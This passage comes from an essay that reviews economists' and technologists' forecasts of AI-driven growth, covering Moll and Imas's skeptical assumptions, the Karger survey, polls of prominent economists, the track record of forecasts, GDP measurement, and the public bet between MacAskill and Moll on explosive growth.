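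The authors have ties to Anthropic, which sells AI. Korinek heads a research group there, and SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force* reports that Jones recently went on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. The institute published the paper, and the authors used Anthropic's AI, Claude, as a research and writing assistant. Anthropic benefits if people expect AI to be powerful, though a scenario that leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed is an odd way to promote it.

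### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept the technologists' predictions about AI itself. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities has already begun. Yet they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline. Their forecast already assumes that AI models will improve, so pointing to a better model doesn't rebut it.

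They suggest thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, and it takes growth of 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, people would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This comparison is a useful check on casual predictions of 15% growth, but it isn't much of an argument against them, since a farmer in 1750 would have found today's incomes just as absurd.

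Moll and Imas grant that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, but object that it does so only if five assumptions all hold.

**Fast automation across the whole economy.** This is probably the assumption most likely to fail. The best answer to doubts about it is that double-digit growth doesn't require automating the whole economy. In the weak-link example, making half of all tasks free within ten years adds 15% a year if displaced workers move to other tasks. But automating even half of tasks in that time would be very fast. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that governments would struggle to stop such a valuable technology, and point out that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad. Smugglers got around the export bans, but the smuggling began in the 1780s and the bans lasted until the 1840s, so the example is weak evidence about the next 15 years.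 In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the...* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he expects AI to get "really, really good" but to enter the economy more slowly than people think.

**Continued high spending on what AI automates.** People may spend their gains on things that AI can't make cheap, such as care from another person, messy jobs or scarce land. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that people want other people to do perhaps 5 to 10% of tasks. Even if the share were 25%, and tasks were harder to substitute than in the example above, output could rise eightfold over 15 years, or about 15% a year. They also estimate that the world has enough unused land and energy for output to grow about a hundredfold. The 25% is the weak point in this argument, because slow progress in robotics could easily push the share that high even if people's preferences don't.

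Explosive growth assumes that someone will buy the output and that firms will invest to produce it. Martin Ford, a writer quoted in the post *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* on Imas's blog, argued that mass automation would destroy demand because workers are also customers. But the income doesn't disappear. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total wages stay about where they would have been without AI, and capital owners receive nearly all the gains. They could spend the money, invest it in more AI or pay taxes on it. They could also leave it idle, and Korinek and colleagues don't model what a collapse in spending would do. The assumption about investment looks even weaker, because actual AI investment fell far short of the optimal level in GATE.

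AI-driven cyberattacks could prevent explosive growth if they destroyed enough value. Breaking one weak link can stop a whole chain of production, which makes attacks more damaging. Jones warns that someone could use a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Still, a single attack that destroyed 5% of GDP would cut growth from 15% to about 9% for a year, and growth could then recover. To keep growth in single digits for 15 years, attacks would have to be frequent, or frightening enough to make firms stop using AI.

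**Explosive progress in technology because AI automates research.** Moll and Imas's case is weaker here, because explosive growth doesn't strictly require this assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% growth from cheap AI workers with no technological progress, and the Anthropic model gets 15% with almost no help from new ideas. However, both calculations assume very capable, cheap AI. If developing that AI requires AI to improve itself, as Anthropic thinks its extreme scenario does, then automated AI research is still necessary, though a wider revolution in science isn't.

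Double-digit growth needs rapid adoption and heavy investment at the same time, but it doesn't need all five in full. Moll and Imas have bet money that growth won't reach 15% in the next few years.

Moll and Imas also try to explain why AI insiders expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has talked about growth of 10 to 15%, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas think insiders mostly extrapolate from their surroundings. A programmer who has watched AI transform software may expect the same everywhere, but hospitals and building sites work differently, and software is a small part of GDP. Insiders may also believe what suits them, or be swayed by the elegance of the mathematics in growth theory.

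The first explanation is plausible, and it mirrors Korinek's complaint that economists are too attached to the lessons of past automation. But neither account shows which side is right. Spending all day among AI researchers, for example, could distort someone's view of the economy or help them see a real change early.

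## What economists forecast and how forecasts have fared

Economists who publish AI forecasts or sign public statements may not be typical of their profession. To reach a wider group, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They also surveyed 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest in AI policy. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics.

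### A survey that separates AI progress from growth

Everyone gave an overall best guess for growth, and then further guesses that assumed one of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
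- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They therefore gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, almost the same as the AI experts' 62%, which is evidence against the second charge, that economists assume too little capability.

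The table shows each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, best guess | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, best guess | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' best guess of 2.5% to 2029 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%.

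The early forecasts are a poor test of the third charge, that economists expect too little growth even from very capable AI. They cover 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so most of the growth would come before that AI existed. The later forecasts are a much better test because, by 2045, firms would have had 14 years to use machines that surpass people at most tasks. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%, and the typical economist gave a 10% chance to growth above 7%.

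*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey of the same title, lists the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centres take years to build, populations are ageing, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The economists also expected that under rapid AI progress, the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Fewer workers means less output, and they expected output per hour to grow somewhat faster than GDP, at 4% a year.

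These are sensible reasons to expect a delay, but 14 years is a long one for machines that cost no more than the people they replace. This is the best evidence for the third charge. However, the AI experts' median was 5.3%, so economists are not alone in expecting growth far below 30%.

The sample is the survey's main weakness. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished. The researchers dropped 26 who didn't fit the groups. Of the 69 economists they kept, only two belonged to the "well-known" category, which included Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in willingness to spend eight hours on questions about AI, and economists who find the subject silly probably declined. The survey also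 displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards them.

### Polls of prominent economists

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls the kind of famous economists that Karger and colleagues mostly failed to recruit. In its poll *AI and Productivity Growth*, which appears to date from 2023, 18 of 38 American economists agreed that AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the two decades after 2033. Another 19 were uncertain, and only William Nordhaus of Yale disagreed. But only eight expected the effect to be substantially bigger than the internet's. Richard Thaler of Chicago, who was not among them, asked why AI should make a difference if the internet and the smartphone together had not.

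In late 2025 the Kent Clark Center asked economists about growth over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the American panel expected a substantial increase, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European panel's answers were almost the same.

Neither poll defined "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, agreed with the statement in the later poll, saying he thought AI would more likely than not raise productivity growth by at least half a percentage point, the figure Cowen gives. An economist can therefore expect a substantial effect and still be criticized for underrating AI. The polls do show that Acemoglu's confidence in a small effect is a minority view among his most eminent colleagues, most of whom either expect a larger effect or don't know.

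### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded from his list of forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists would forecast much faster growth if they expected more capable machines. Karger and colleagues tested this with the economists in their study and reached the opposite conclusion.

They split the variance of the economists' growth forecasts, a measure of how spread out they were, by cause. For growth to 2030, about 84% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. The split for 2050 was similar.

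The 0.3% is weaker evidence against Cunningham's view than it looks. The most sceptical quarter of economists in the sample gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and the most optimistic quarter gave it 20% or more. Suppose one economist puts the chance at 6.7% and another at 20%, and both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth. Their overall growth forecasts would differ by only 0.13 points. If both thought it would add 12 points, their forecasts would differ by 1.6 points. So disagreement about AI progress has little effect on these forecasts largely because most of the economists think even very capable AI would add little growth.

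The calculation also requires assuming that everyone who expects "rapid" progress pictures the same AI, though one person may picture AI just past the threshold and another may picture AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it made little difference, because respondents' written explanations suggest they pictured similar AI.

Both sides are probably right about different economists. Acemoglu and Epoch AI assume AI with very different capabilities, which, as Cunningham says, explains much of the gap between their numbers. But even when economists assume highly capable AI, they disagree about its effect on growth, and better AI models alone won't settle that disagreement. An update to the survey also suggests this. A separate panel that answered in February 2026 gave rapid progress higher odds than the original respondents had, but its economic forecasts were about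 the same.

Forecasters who disagree about AI don't seem to converge after studying each other's arguments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert 25%. The institute then had them read each other's arguments and offered rewards for predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5%, and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case in a way that side accepted, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

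In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), Clancy, the sceptic in the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, recounts the disagreement and offers an explanation. He thinks the arguments on both sides are weak, because growth models produce explosive growth under some assumptions and normal growth under others, and nobody has good evidence about which assumptions are right. People therefore fall back on their prior beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

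This seems the most convincing account of the stalemate. But if the arguments are too weak to move an economist from 2% to 25%, neither side has grounds for much confidence in its number.

### The record on AI progress

Most forecasts of AI's abilities that can now be checked were too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

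Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, was also too cautious. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

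Forecasts could also be too bullish. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, described AI advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

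None of the groups Todd scored was made up of economists. The best available check on economists is to compare the survey's scenarios with what AI can do in December 2026, four years before the deadline. In November, the AI evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The slow scenario required AI to do half of one-day programming jobs by the end of 2030. Those freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, but AI appears to meet that requirement already. It can't yet do almost all five-day jobs, as the moderate scenario requires, which would take much higher reliability.

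Progress in mathematics has gone further and looks more like the rapid scenario. In 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Success in software and mathematics is no evidence that a robot can clean a kitchen. Even so, the 39% chance that economists gave to slow progress now looks too high. This gives some support to the second charge, although superforecasters and the public gave slow progress even higher chances, 45% and 41%.

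### The record on output

Economic growth has been far less surprising. Measuring AI's contribution to it requires separating spending on AI from gains in productivity. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Acemoglu's forecasts and the explosive-growth models are instead about how much AI increases what the economy can produce.

Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on American data centres and their equipment, according to Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that spending will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railway boom. That total is still less than half of what Epoch's GATE model implied the world should have invested in 2025 alone.

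Yet this spending has added little to GDP. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He found that the investment had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that three quarters of the extra investment goes on imports, which don't count towards GDP. The boom has also pushed up share prices, which makes shareholders more willing to spend. Including this raises the effect to about 0.6%. These figures are totals since mid-2024, so the effect on yearly growth is smaller. They come from a single model, as Furman stresses, and leave out any productivity gains.

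He thinks those gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November. They attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to factors that predate generative AI, and find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect large and lasting productivity effects eventually. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

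Feng (2026), writing for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, asked two economists whether AI had really raised productivity (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Furman guessed that it might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Acemoglu's method implies that AI will raise output by about 1.2% over ten years, so if Furman is right, AI is ahead of that pace. Furman expected labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejected the 10% he associates with Silicon Valley. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD was more pessimistic, and calculated that American TFP had fallen in 2026.

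### What GDP may miss

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP figures, has no separate line for AI in its national accounts, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* explains. Researchers have to infer AI's effect from differences between industries, and the BEA's own estimates become less reliable when it changes its assumptions about when AI became widespread.

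Free AI services can lower GDP, for example when someone gets good legal advice from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer. Firms that are still learning to use AI also spend a lot of working time on it before they see any benefit. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, commenting on the late-2025 Kent Clark Center poll, said the statistics would probably understate productivity gains at first and overstate them later.

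In a Federal Reserve survey of American firms, executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than the measured gains (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*). Either the measurements miss some of the gains or the executives overestimate them. The gains also seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from lower costs, which supports Cowen's complaint that Acemoglu counted only cost savings.

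Statistics could easily understate growth by half a percentage point, which matters a lot for judging Acemoglu's forecast, but they could not plausibly miss explosive growth. If true growth were 10% and the statistics showed 2.5%, they would be leaving out about $2.5 trillion of new output every year, or 25 times the combined annual revenue that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Economic growth has been ordinary so far, but this is only weak evidence against models of explosive growth, because most of them require AI that can replace nearly all workers, and today's AI can't.

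### A bet on explosive growth

In August 2026 five people agreed to a bet on part of the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak means a rebound from a recession won't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

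MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each on the same side, and Andrew Ho, who is not the Ho of Epoch AI, staked $100,000 against each. The stakes total $60,000 against $240,000, which gives odds of four to one. Someone who cared only about the expected payout would bet on fast growth if they thought its chance was above 20%, and against it if they thought it was lower.

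Five people settled on 20% over two days on social media, so it is not a market price, and it should not be read as either side's estimate. Moll has called growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, so he presumably puts the chance of 15% growth far below 20% and thinks the terms favor him. MacAskill's side may think the chance is 25% or 60%. Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-blogger, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* that he would side with Moll.

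The payoffs also distort the odds. If MacAskill's side wins, the country will be much richer, and an extra $100,000 will probably matter less to the winners than it would today. A purely selfish bettor would therefore want better than a 20% chance before backing fast growth. MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, which changes that calculation for him. Nobody has put money in escrow, so the winners also have to trust the losers to pay, possibly during an enormous economic upheaval.

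Moll's side could win the bet and still be wrong about explosive growth, if that growth arrives in 2040. It could also lose because of a single year of growth like 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario, even if growth then fell.
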